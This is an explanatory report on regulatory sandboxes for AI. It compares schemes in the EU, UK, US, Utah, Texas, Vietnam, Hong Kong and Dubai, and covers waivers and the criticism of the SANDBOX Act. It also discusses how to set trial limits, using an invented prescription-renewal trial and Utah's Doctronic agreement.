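# Regulatory sandboxes for advanced AI: designing, supervising and extending limited trials

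## What a regulatory sandbox is and how it came to be used for AI

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a new product or practice under a regulator's supervision and on agreed conditions. Financial regulators used the method first, and governments have since adopted it for artificial intelligence. The company learns how the law applies to its product, and the regulator sees the technology in use before having to settle the rules.

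Take an AI system that renews prescriptions for long-term medication. A patient asks for more of the same tablets, and the system checks the record and either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. Suppose that the law requires a doctor to sign every renewal, so that the company cannot sell the system in the form in which it works. The company applies to the health regulator, and the two agree on a trial in one region: 20 clinics, 200 patients at each, one decision per patient, 4,000 decisions in all. For a fixed period, and in those clinics only, the system may renew without the signature. In return the company reports its errors, opens its records to the regulator and stops if the regulator tells it to. When the period ends, the old rule applies again. (The trial is invented; later calculations use its numbers.)

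This case illustrates most of the vocabulary. The company is the participant. The restrictions on place, numbers and time are the trial limits, and the temporary exemption from the signature rule is a waiver. The agreement on aims, methods, timetable and safeguards is the sandbox plan. At the end, the regulator writes an exit report on what it did, found and learned.

The word "sandbox" can mislead readers who know it from computing, where it means a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software. A Greek press article, newmoney's *ΕΕ*, similarly describes the EU's AI sandboxes as isolated digital spaces that keep an unknown system out of real infrastructure. Some projects may stay inside such a space, but the European Commission's regulation of November 2026 on AI sandboxes, whose preamble Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces, also provides for testing in real-world conditions.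 The prescription trial would take place in such conditions, with patients waiting for real tablets.

A laboratory test of the same system would run it on old records. That can show whether it agrees with doctors on past cases, but not what a busy clinic does once it starts to rely on the answers. In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a few real customers at first and then to more. The developer picks the customers, sets the limits, keeps the results and decides alone when to expand. The law applies in full throughout.

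A policy pilot tries out a public policy in some places before the government decides whether to adopt it everywhere, as China has done with many reforms. Unlike a sandbox, it tests the policy itself and usually covers everyone in the place rather than one admitted company. A special economic zone also changes the rules in one area, but it does so for any firm that sets up there, and it normally has no end date and isn't set up to answer a particular question.

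Sandboxes and policy pilots overlap. Under the UK government's plans in *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), ministers could make a relaxed rule permanent if testing shows that the new approach is safe and effective. The prescription trial would then test the signature rule as well as the software. Twenty clinics that volunteered because they like new technology might be adequate for testing the software but still provide poor evidence about the rule.

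### Guidance or exemption

Published definitions differ on whether a regulatory sandbox must involve lifting a rule. The UK government's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a pamphlet for businesses, describes a supervised, time-limited environment for tests "with certain regulatory requirements temporarily modified". *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) uses a wider definition, which requires only a supervised space where companies can test innovative products in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The wider definition is more useful for AI because several of the main schemes don't lift any rules.

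Those are advisory sandboxes, which give guidance on existing rules. Britain's AI Growth Lab, which opened with legal services in June 2026, is one. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) lists four regulators that will support participants, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, and states that legal requirements stay the same. According to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026), the first cohort has room for around 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months, and open questions include client confidentiality and data protection.

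In an advisory version of the prescription trial, a doctor would still sign every renewal. The company would learn how carefully the doctor must check the system's proposal before signing, and whether its use of patient records is lawful. This guidance can be useful because companies are often held back by an old rule that nobody has yet applied to a product like theirs, rather than by an outright ban.

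The US SANDBOX Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would go further by letting AI developers and deployers apply to have federal regulations that impede them waived or modified. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the agencies that judge the requests, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025). Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that the government could grant waivers for two years at a time.

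The EU's scheme is nearer the advisory end, though accounts of it differ. *Regulatory Sandbox*, a German article in Digital Magazin, reports that the scheme leaves room for targeted, temporary relief from individual duties such as documentation. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Europalov, is the better authority. It describes guidance, advice, supervision and support for conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system has to pass before sale), all aimed at compliance, and offers no general exemption from the Act.

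Completing a trial in either kind of sandbox, even without a mistake, does not give a company a licence to sell its product. Under the EU regulation, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell, although the bodies that later assess the system should give the exit report favourable weight. An official of Vietnam's science ministry told Việt Nam News that a certificate of participation there is valid only within the trial.

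Schemes also limit the scope of trials in different ways, including by sector and by area. Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox++ covers only finance, including banking, securities, asset management, insurance, pension funds and stored-value payment facilities, according to CoinGeek. In Vietnam, each certificate must state the trial's area, duration, scale and any exemptions. The type of limit tends to determine who is in charge, since the sector's regulator usually oversees a sectoral trial and a city or province oversees a geographic one. The prescription trial is limited to one region and one medical task, so it will have to deal with both kinds of authority.

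### Who takes part, and what they want

The central authority sets the programme's common rules and is responsible for the programme as a whole. It may be a national ministry or, in the EU, the Commission. It wants trials to follow the same rules everywhere and their results to be recognised elsewhere. The EU preamble repeatedly mentions the aims of avoiding fragmentation and securing mutual recognition of results.

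The local authority, which may be a city, a province, a US state or an EU member state, hosts or runs the trial. It too wants a good trial, but it also wants the company, the jobs and better services for its residents. For example, WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, openly presents Dubai's sandbox programme as part of a plan to double the city's economy over ten years and make it a global hub for innovation.

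A participant joins a sandbox to reach the market sooner and with less legal doubt. Testing with real users also gives it feedback and performance data that it could not get in a laboratory.

The people exposed to the trial, in this case the patients, want the right tablets and someone who answers for a wrong decision. Presumably they also want to know that they are part of an experiment. Unlike the other parties, they do not negotiate the sandbox plan. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025) favour sandboxes on the whole, but in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* they find it problematic that legislators so readily make human relations and economic interests the subject of experiments.

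### From British fintech to the AI Act

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for financial technology. Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, traces the concept to British fintech regulation that year and cites studies that credit such schemes with reducing legal uncertainty and raising venture investment.

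Other countries copied it quickly. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article, puts the number of jurisdictions at just under a hundred and measures the sandbox's success by that number, though adoption shows only that regulators liked the idea. Sandboxes also spread to other sectors, and Marcelin lists transport, energy, telecommunications and health. Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* adds insurance, where companies test new underwriting models under relaxed rules. In law, the government-funded body LawtechUK began a pilot with five firms in December 2020, according to Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab*.

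The UK and Norway had sandboxes for AI products by 2022, before the EU made them an obligation. The Commission included AI sandboxes in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the final Act of 2024 requires every member state to set one up or take part in one.

Article 3(55) of the Act defines the AI regulatory sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority". Providers or prospective providers can use it to develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, where appropriate in real-world conditions. They do this under a sandbox plan, for a limited time and with regulatory supervision. Longo and colleagues point out that most of these elements come from sandboxes in other sectors, and that the Act added the plan and the explicit mention of real-world conditions. The definition does not mention the people subject to real-world tests or how central and local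 authorities divide the work.

Member states were slow to act on it. By August 2025, according to a count that Marcelin cites, only Spain had an operating sandbox, and 16 of the 27 had not yet communicated any plans. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, began simulating a sandbox with two medical AI products in May 2025 and published the final report in March 2026, according to its *AI regulatory sandboxes*. In June 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to August 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

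Spain closed its sandbox that same month. Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the ministry received 44 applications and took participants through training, adapting their systems and checking them against the AI Act, at a cost of about €4.3 million. Marcelin reports that 12 systems were admitted. The "con éxito" ("successfully") in the article's title is the ministry's own assessment.

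On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, not only those for AI. The principles cover temporary exemptions and are a non-binding recommendation, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.

### The main AI schemes in December 2026

Two American states have legislated ahead of Congress. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and lets a state office agree temporary relief from state rules with individual companies. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, allows trials of up to 36 months under the state's Department of Information Resources. The federal bill was still a proposal in January, when Kraus (2026) examined it in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. In Britain, the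 waiver powers depend on a Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK government promised to have them ready for use in 2027 in its press release of 7 September 2026, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*.

| Scheme | Date | Type | Status | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: AI Act sandboxes | Act 2024; detailed rules 10 November 2026 | Mainly advisory | National sandboxes due by 2 August 2027; Spain's first one finished in June 2026 | Europalov; Infobae |
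| UK: AI Growth Lab | 8 June 2026 | Advisory; legal services first | Applications for the first cohort closed on 27 September 2026 | MLex |
| UK: Regulating for Growth Bill | Announced May 2026 | Waiver; all sectors | Powers promised for 2027 | UK government |
| US: SANDBOX Act (S. 2750) | 10 September 2025 | Waiver; federal rules | Introduced; still a proposal in January 2026 | Akin; Kraus |
| Utah | May 2024 | Waiver; state rules | Statute in effect since May 2024 | The state's Act |
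| Texas | 1 January 2026 | Waiver; state rules | Statute in effect since January 2026 | The state's Act |
| Vietnam | Law 1 March 2026; decree 1 May 2026 | Waiver; area fixed for each trial | In force; provinces or ministries approve trials | Việt Nam News |
| Hong Kong: GenA.I. Sandbox++ | March 2026 | Advisory, with free computing power; finance only | Application period ended on 30 June 2026 | CoinGeek |
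| Dubai: AI Sandbox | 28 October 2026 | Advisory, with exemptions possible | Applications open until 18 December 2026 | WAM |

Much of the status column consists of statutes, deadlines and calls for applications. There is little evidence from finished trials of AI, so older experience from finance, medical devices and self-driving cars is especially important.

### Why advanced AI strains the model

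The fintech sandbox suited a product with one provider, one regulator and a fairly settled design. Advanced AI often has none of these. The term here means general-purpose models and the agents built on them that carry out long tasks with little human help.

A region can decide which 20 clinics may use the prescription system, but it has much less control over the underlying model, which may run on servers abroad and belong to a developer that never applied to the sandbox. National governments face this problem too. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A province can hardly do the same. Longo and colleagues recommend that EU states run joint sandboxes instead of nearly 30 separate ones, partly to stop companies from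 choosing the most lenient.

Developers also change their models while a trial is running. If the developer swaps in a new version after 2,500 of the 4,000 renewals, the authority has only 1,500 decisions on the version the developer would sell. It could forbid updates, but then it may spend months studying a model that the developer has already replaced, and it would still have to allow security fixes. The EU rules touch on this at entry. According to newmoney, an applicant has to show that its system is not yet on the market or has changed so substantially that it needs a fresh check. If a model changes every few weeks, somebody has to ask that question again during the trial, perhaps more than once.

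One AI system can also serve many sectors. The model that renews prescriptions could answer patients' legal questions or handle their insurance claims, and each use has its own regulator. Even the Growth Lab, confined to legal services, needs four regulators. The British government wants its future powers to cover AI sandboxes that span several sectors, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*. The laws overlap too. Longo and colleagues note that a high-risk AI system that also counts as a digital product must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has its own sandbox, and they propose testing for both in one place.

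AI agents make it harder to assign responsibility. Solicitors Journal's *Call for evidence on AI regulation* quotes Rebecca Parry, a law professor, who observes that existing law largely assumes that whoever decides on an act also carries it out. The doctor's signature on a prescription relies on that assumption, tying the decision to a person who answers for it. A trial that lifts the signature rule removes that person from 4,000 decisions, so the sandbox plan has to name someone else to answer for them.

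## Deciding whether a trial is needed and which rules to lift

The company in the prescription example cannot sell its system because a doctor has to sign every renewal. Before the health regulator lifts that rule for 4,000 decisions, it should check that the rule is actually what prevents the sale and that nothing simpler than a trial would solve the problem.

### Naming the obstacle and finding its source

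Companies often don't say exactly what stops them from testing. According to the UK government, businesses complain of high costs before testing can begin, doubt about what the law permits, rules that differ between regulators, and the risk of penalties if a regulator reads a rule differently. A company with these complaints may not face a ban. It needs an answer if it doesn't know what the law permits, or an agreement between regulators if they read the same duty differently.

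The regulator should therefore state the obstacle in one sentence, such as "the system may not issue a renewal that no doctor has signed". It should then ask what would happen if the rule were lifted. If the clinics' insurers refused to cover unsigned renewals, the clinics would still require signatures and a waiver would change nothing.

The next step is to find the source of the obstacle, because that determines who can remove it. The signature rule might come from an Act of parliament, a ministry's regulation, a regulator's guidance or only the habits of the profession. A regulator can rewrite its own guidance, but it usually can't suspend an Act unless parliament has given it that power.

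Three requests, two from American business groups and one from a think tank, show how much this matters. Kraus found them among the replies when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked which federal rules hinder AI:

- Business Roundtable wanted the Federal Reserve to ensure that its 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models does not cover generative AI. The Federal Reserve could settle that by publishing a clarification.
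- The Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport rules that assume a human operator. Kraus suggests that self-driving cars arguably need new standards here, rather than no standards.
- The Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the lender's duty to explain why it refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. This obstacle is real, but the duty also stands in a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An agency that suspended only its own regulation would leave the duty in force.

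### Choosing between a trial and other tools

A trial takes months of work on both sides and exposes real people to a system that may fail. It is worth running only if the authority needs to know something it can't find out more easily.

| What stands in the way | Better tool | In the prescription example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows how an existing rule applies | Guidance | How closely must the doctor read the system's proposal before signing? |
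| Everyone accepts the aim of the rule, but nobody agrees how to measure it | Technical standard | Which error rate, on which test records, counts as safe? |
| An approval procedure exists and the company has not completed it | Ordinary approval | The system is a medical device and nobody has assessed it |
| The rule plainly serves no purpose any more | Change in the law | The rule demands a signature in ink |
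| The rule blocks the product, and only real use can show whether people are safe without it | Trial with a waiver | Does anyone catch the system's errors once no doctor signs? |

A government may need several of these tools at once. In October 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in healthcare. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) explains that ordinary approval, a single assessment before sale, may give too little assurance because developers update AI products often and the products perform differently from one clinic to another. The government promised new legislation, clearer guidance and closer checks after sale. At the same time the medicines regulator opened a third round of AI Airlock, its sandbox for AI medical devices, and drew the themes for testing from the commission's recommendations. The trials can therefore inform a reform the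 government has already decided to make.

Changing the law without a trial can be quick. Kraus reports that within a month of President Trump's return to office, the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI guidance documents off their websites. That removed whatever burden the documents imposed, but provided no comparison between workers with and without the guidance. The opposite risk is leaving an unsuitable law in place for years. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Long Finance complains that Britain will go on either prosecuting people for riding scooters or ignoring lawbreaking.

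A trial is the wrong tool if it is too small to answer the question. Suppose the prescription system makes a fatal error once in 10,000 renewals. The chance that 4,000 renewals contain no such error is about 67%, so finding none would be weak evidence about the most serious risk. A trial is also pointless if its results would not change whether the authority keeps the signature rule.

### Guidance without a waiver

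As technology secretary, Liz Kendall proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Under the plan quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government unveils AI regulation blueprint to spur innovation across the economy* (2025), companies would test AI in real-world conditions "with some rules and regulations temporarily relaxed under strict supervision". The Lab that opened in June 2026 does not relax any rules, and the government is still seeking the powers that the original plan needs.

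A company applies to the Lab with a product for legal services. The data protection authority and the legal regulators then work with the company on questions that involve more than one regulator. If the company misapplies the guidance, it is presumably still responsible for the breach.

The UK government chose legal services because demand was strong and it believed that clearer, more joined-up information would speed up development. It therefore saw the obstacle as uncertainty about the rules rather than prohibition. The companies it quotes in support are possible applicants, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence for this view. But one of those quoted, Sue Bence of Farringdon, a law firm built around AI, describes the problem well when she places the best opportunities "at the edges of existing regulatory frameworks". Guidance can tell a company whether the rules allow its product, but it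 can't help if they clearly prohibit it.

The Lab may help indirectly with that harder case, because the regulators also intend to look for unintended barriers in their own rules. An advisory sandbox can therefore identify obstacles and their sources, and the regulators may then be able to amend some of the rules without a trial.

### Relief from fines

Under the EU AI Act's model, the substantive rules stay in force, but the authority does not fine a participant that breaks one while following the sandbox plan in good faith. Suppose the prescription company lets doctors sign renewals in batches of 50, and the regulator later decides that nobody can properly check that many patients at once. The company must stop the practice but pays no fine.

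This suits a company that fears penalties for an honest mistake, but not one that wants to drop the signature, because an unsigned renewal would still be unlawful and a doctor or pharmacist who went along with it might also be breaking the law.

### A waiver under the SANDBOX Act

The US SANDBOX Act would allow the company to operate without the rule. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The bill covers federal agencies' regulations, along with their guidance and bulletins, and it includes regulations that Congress ordered an agency to adopt. The Director of OSTP would run the programme, and an application would go through these steps:

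1. The company names each rule that it wants lifted, gives its reasons and the period, lists the foreseeable risks and argues that the benefits outweigh them. It must have a business in the United States or plan to set one up.
2. Within 14 days the Director sends the application to every agency responsible for one of the rules. The agency consults the private sector and technical experts. It then weighs the benefits against risks to health and safety, of economic damage, and of unfair or deceptive practices.
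3. The agency has 90 days to decide and may ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the Director presumes that it has no objection. If it refuses, it must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request.
4. The company may appeal against a refusal to the Director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal answers the agency's concerns. If the Director thinks that it does, the waiver goes ahead despite the agency's refusal.
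5. The company signs an agreement with the Director and the agency on the rules lifted and the measures against each risk. The Director has 45 days from the grant to supply it, and the waiver has no effect until the company has signed.

With an extension and an appeal, the official deadlines add up to 239 days, or nearly eight months, plus the time the company takes to write its appeal. An agency can also tell the company what would make the plan acceptable. The company then has 60 days to revise the plan, and the agency has up to 60 days to review it again.

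A waiver lasts two years, and the company can ask to renew it four times for two years each, up to a total of ten years. The Director must grant a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and cannot fix the breach. The company does not have to show that there is still something to learn from the trial. If the prescription company learned all it needed from its 4,000 prescription renewals in the first year, it could in principle work without the signature for another nine years.

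The Director may also apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to do so, if he or she believes it would advance AI in the United States. The agencies would still review the request, but as Kraus points out, OSTP could appeal a refusal and then decide its own appeal.

Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, supports sandboxes but thinks the bill gives its sandbox the wrong purpose. He wants regulators to learn from the trials and write better rules, and he finds the bill too focused on creating jobs. The bill's text largely supports his criticism. Its four stated purposes are developing AI products, expanding economic opportunities, creating jobs and creating opportunities for innovation. Applicants must describe benefits but not what the regulator would learn. The bill does provide for some learning, since participants must report unexpected risks and the Director must send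 Congress an annual list of rules to amend or repeal.

The bill has not moved since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. Ted Cruz, the bill's sponsor, chairs that committee, so the chairman is unlikely to be blocking it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

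### A waiver under the UK's Regulating for Growth Bill

Under the American bill, a company normally starts the process by asking for a particular rule to be lifted. The UK government plans instead to identify a barrier in legislation, legislate for a sandbox around it and only then invite companies to apply. Admitted companies would agree the scope and safeguards with the authorities before testing.

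Autonomous ships are the main example in the Department for Business and Trade's release *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*, according to which much shipping law dates from long before such vessels existed. Oliver Plunkett, who runs the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity, says in the release that his company has overcome its technological problems but regulation has not kept up. If he is right about the technology, the case for new shipping standards is as strong as the case for a waiver. A sandbox would be most useful for learning what standard-setters can't yet know, such as how crews on other ships react to a vessel with nobody on board.

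The UK government announced the bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, and in July it was still describing powers that it "will seek". In September it promised to have them ready in 2027 and named delivery robots and innovative medical treatments among the possible uses. But bills in a King's Speech do not always become law. Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reports that the new prime minister appears to have shelved another bill from the same speech. The science and technology department, which gathered the evidence for the Growth Lab, no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

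### Rules that a waiver should leave in force

The schemes differ in how precisely they protect other rules.

| Scheme | What it relaxes | What it leaves in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Growth Lab (advisory) | Nothing | All legal requirements |
| Relief from fines (the EU model) | Fines for breaches in good faith | All substantive rules |
| US SANDBOX Act | Named federal regulations and guidance | Federal statutes and state law; consumers' existing claims for actual damages or a court order; criminal law outside the waiver |
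| UK Regulating for Growth Bill | Legislation and regulatory rules that the government selects | Protections for consumers, workers and human rights, in general terms |

The British promise comes from a government briefing quoted in Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026) similarly refers to "strong protections". These are broad categories, and ministers will have to list the laws they cover before anyone can tell whether a trial could relax, say, a worker's right to rest breaks.

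The American bill is more exact about legal form but excludes no subject, not even rules that protect life or fundamental rights. An agency must weigh a danger to life against the benefits, and may conclude that the benefits are greater. The bill also defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which seems to leave out a wrongly refused loan.

An absolute ban on lifting rules that protect life would be hard to write. Nearly every rule in medicine does that, including the signature rule, so the ban would rule out the prescription trial. A more workable approach is to let a trial lift such a rule if it protects people in another way. If no doctor signs, a pharmacist might check every renewal for dangerous drug combinations, and the authority must be able to stop the trial immediately. The British plans include a power to pause or stop testing when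 risks emerge. Under the American bill, the Director can revoke a waiver only for a breach of the agreement, and only after giving the company at least 30 days to correct it, so the agency would have to write any power to stop a trial sooner into the agreement.

Some other rules should stay in force without such a substitute:

- **Claims for compensation.** The patients did not negotiate the sandbox plan, so the company and the regulator should not be able to sign away their right to sue.
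- **Fundamental rights,** such as equal treatment and privacy. A trial can find out whether a system discriminates without first making discrimination lawful.
- **Duties to keep records, report harm and inform the people affected.** Without them the authority can't learn from the trial or know when to stop it.
- **Rules that protect outsiders.** A waiver for 20 clinics should not lower the protection of patients at the twenty-first.

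### Would waivers become favours?

The sharpest criticism of the SANDBOX Act concerns who would get the waivers. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin, policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, writes that OSTP could give individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions with little transparency, which he calls "dispensing political favors". His organization campaigns for stronger public protections. The consumer group Public Citizen describes the waivers as "hall passes" for companies with unsafe products. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress called the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

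One supporter, Loesel (2025), argues in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test* that AI developers still work under rules made for the static software of past decades. The bill's defenders can reply to the charge of favouritism that participants must still follow all other laws, and must disclose risks and report harm.

The bill's text gives a good deal of support to the critics' concern about favours. A White House official can overrule the agency that knows the rule best, and the benefits an applicant may cite are so broad that almost any company could claim one. The public can comment on the general criteria but not on individual applications. A company's rival must apply separately for the same waiver, and the bill doesn't require the Director to treat the two alike.

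The bill provides more transparency than the phrase "little transparency" suggests. It requires agencies to record their reasons and lets courts review those records. The Director must report to Congress every year on who received a waiver, which rules it covered and how many consumers it affected. Any company may apply to use a waiver that the Director obtained on his or her own initiative. The waiver power is also not "nearly limitless", because it doesn't extend to statutes. But the checks on it have gaps. The yearly report may arrive long after a waiver takes effect, participants need not publish trade secrets, and the list of decisions open to judicial review does not expressly mention the Director's ruling on an appeal.

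The reply that other law still applies is accurate. Nothing in the bill blocks states from enforcing their own AI laws, contrary to an objection in the AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills*, and the bill requires the Director to coordinate with similar state programmes. But the reply is only partly reassuring, because the waived rule may be the one that would have prevented the harm. A patient who received the wrong tablets could still sue, but only after the injury, and perhaps without being able to cite the missing signature as a breach.

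The duty to disclose is narrower than the reply suggests. A participant must publish, on a website or by similar means, that the product is on trial, that it may not work as intended and what risks the agency identified. It must do this before it serves consumers. If someone is harmed, the participant must notify the Director and the agency within 72 hours. The bill does not require it to tell other users, and few patients collecting a repeat prescription will have read the company's website.

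Critics also object to the length of the waivers. Dozens of public interest organisations signed a letter against the bill on 9 December, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*. The copy published by the writers' union WGA argues that ten years is far longer than any pilot could need. This objection is hard to rebut from the bill's text, because renewal does not depend on whether the trial still has a question to answer. A company could therefore compete for ten years without a rule that binds its rivals, which is closer to a privilege than a trial.

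The British design reduces the risk of favours to individual applicants, because the government would set up each sandbox by legislation before choosing among them. Ministers would still have discretion earlier, when they decide which barriers deserve a sandbox, and a company with access to them could press them to lift the rule that troubles it most. The government also wants ministers to issue "strategic steers" to regulators on how to support growth. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons expects the extent of ministers' powers to be particularly controversial in the House of Lords.

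## Setting the limits of the trial

Once the health regulator agrees to lift the signature rule, it must decide how much the prescription system may do without a signature. The trial limits replace some of the protection that the rule gave patients. Such limits also matter in the EU, although its sandboxes lift few rules. Genicot (2024), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, points out that testing a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions does not count as placing it on the market, so most of the AI Act's requirements for such systems don't apply during the test. The participant and the authority must agree on the numerical limits in the sandbox plan.

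In October 2025, Utah began a real trial much like the invented one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out its terms. For 12 months, Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Each renewal carried a doctor's name, but after the first phase no doctor had to look at it before it reached the pharmacist.

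### Place, task and users

Doctronic could renew prescriptions only for Utah residents and send them only to pharmacists licensed in Utah. These conditions limited the legal effect of the software's decisions, because the waiver did not cover a renewal for someone in Nevada. They did not confine the software itself, which runs on cloud servers and belongs to a company with doctors in all 50 states.

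Geographic limits work better for a vehicle or a clinic than for software. If a city restricts a self-driving car to certain streets, any accidents will happen on or near those streets, and an inspector can visit a clinic. Software can serve every region at once from the same servers, so a fault that appears in one region may appear in all of them. The provider often has to guess a user's location from a network address, and it can't recall advice or code that the user has passed on. A geographic limit on software therefore works best when the authority ties it to people or things with a known location, such as licensed pharmacists or verified residents.

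Limiting a trial to one sector only loosely restricts a general-purpose model. A system in a health trial could renew a prescription, suggest a diagnosis and advise on surgery without leaving the sector. Utah limits trials by task instead. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks. Doctronic's system could not start a new prescription or change a dose. Another participant, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with medicines applied to the skin, but not tablets.

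Even when a trial is limited to a narrow task, users may bring up other matters. A patient who asks for more blood pressure tablets may mention chest pain, and the sandbox plan must specify how the system responds. Utah requires the system to stop and hand the case to a person.

Limits on who can use the system exclude the people an error would harm most. Nolla's system must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. Legion Health's trial covers psychiatric drugs, and its system must send a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidality or mania, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These exclusions work only if the system detects the condition, which often depends on what patients tell it. A trial that excludes pregnant patients, for example, also can't show how the system would treat them, so a later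 approval should not cover them by default.

### Numbers, time and money

A cap on decisions limits how many can go wrong, but some decisions have higher stakes than others. Doctronic's list of 192 drugs ran from vitamin C to apixaban, a blood thinner. Originally, a doctor had to check the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, whatever the drug. In principle, 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have ended the check for blood thinners too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the agreement so that each group of drugs has to reach 250 renewals separately, and it took two drugs off the list. If the groups match the list's nine classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before every group reaches 250.

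In the next phase, doctors review the renewals of another 1,000 patients after the system has issued them. From then on, they review a sample of 5 to 10 percent each month. The phases determine how closely doctors check the system but do not limit how many renewals it may issue.

A time limit likewise restricts how long the exemption lasts but not how much happens each day. A Utah trial lasts up to 12 months, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may grant two extensions of 12 months each. Doctronic's year began when the parties signed, so preparation used up part of it. About three months after launch, a doctor still had to authorise every renewal, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A company in that position has a reason to hurry through the most closely supervised phase. Utah counters this by making the next phase depend on results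 and the office's approval, regardless of the date.

The length of each prescription also matters. Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and a wrong 90-day renewal can do harm for three times as long as a 30-day one before anyone reviews it.

If a trial handles money, the authority can cap each transaction and the total. An AI system that may make 100 payments of up to €500 can't misdirect more than €50,000 through them. But if it can also sign contracts or change a supplier's bank details, it can cause losses that the caps don't limit. The authority can't cap injuries in this way. Insurance helps pay for injuries but doesn't prevent them, and Utah requires companies in its clinical trials to carry insurance that covers AI-related harm, or to self-insure, before they enrol a patient.

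### The exposure calculation

The regulator can estimate how many people a trial might harm. For the prescription trial it needs the number of decisions, the worst plausible rate of serious errors, and the share of those errors that nobody catches before the patient takes the tablets. Suppose it sets the error rate at 0.5 percent and expects pharmacists to miss one serious error in ten:

4,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 2 patients harmed

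The system would make 20 serious errors. Pharmacists would catch 18 of them, and two patients would come to harm. Changing the limits changes the result:

| Trial | Decisions | Serious errors | Share uncaught | Patients harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | 4,000 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Lower cap on volume | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |
| Stronger human review | 4,000 | 20 | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
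| Both | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |
| No human review | 4,000 | 20 | All | 20 |

With the lower cap, the regulator loses three quarters of its evidence. Stronger review keeps all 4,000 decisions, but if a doctor has to check every renewal, the trial no longer shows what happens without a doctor. It would be better to strengthen review by giving pharmacists more time and the patient's full record.

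The figure of two harmed patients is an average. If errors occur independently, there is about a 14 percent chance that no patients are harmed and about a 5 percent chance that five or more are. Before the trial begins, the regulator should consider whether it could defend its decision to allow the trial if five patients were harmed.

Utah's phased review would only slightly reduce the expected number of patients harmed. Suppose doctors check the first 250 of the 4,000 renewals before issue and catch every error. The other 3,750 still go out with only the pharmacist's check, so the expected number falls from 2 to about 1.9. The early checks are useful mainly because they can reveal a system that is much worse than the regulator assumed. If 5 percent of renewals contained serious errors, doctors would find 12 or 13 among the first 250 and could stop the trial there.

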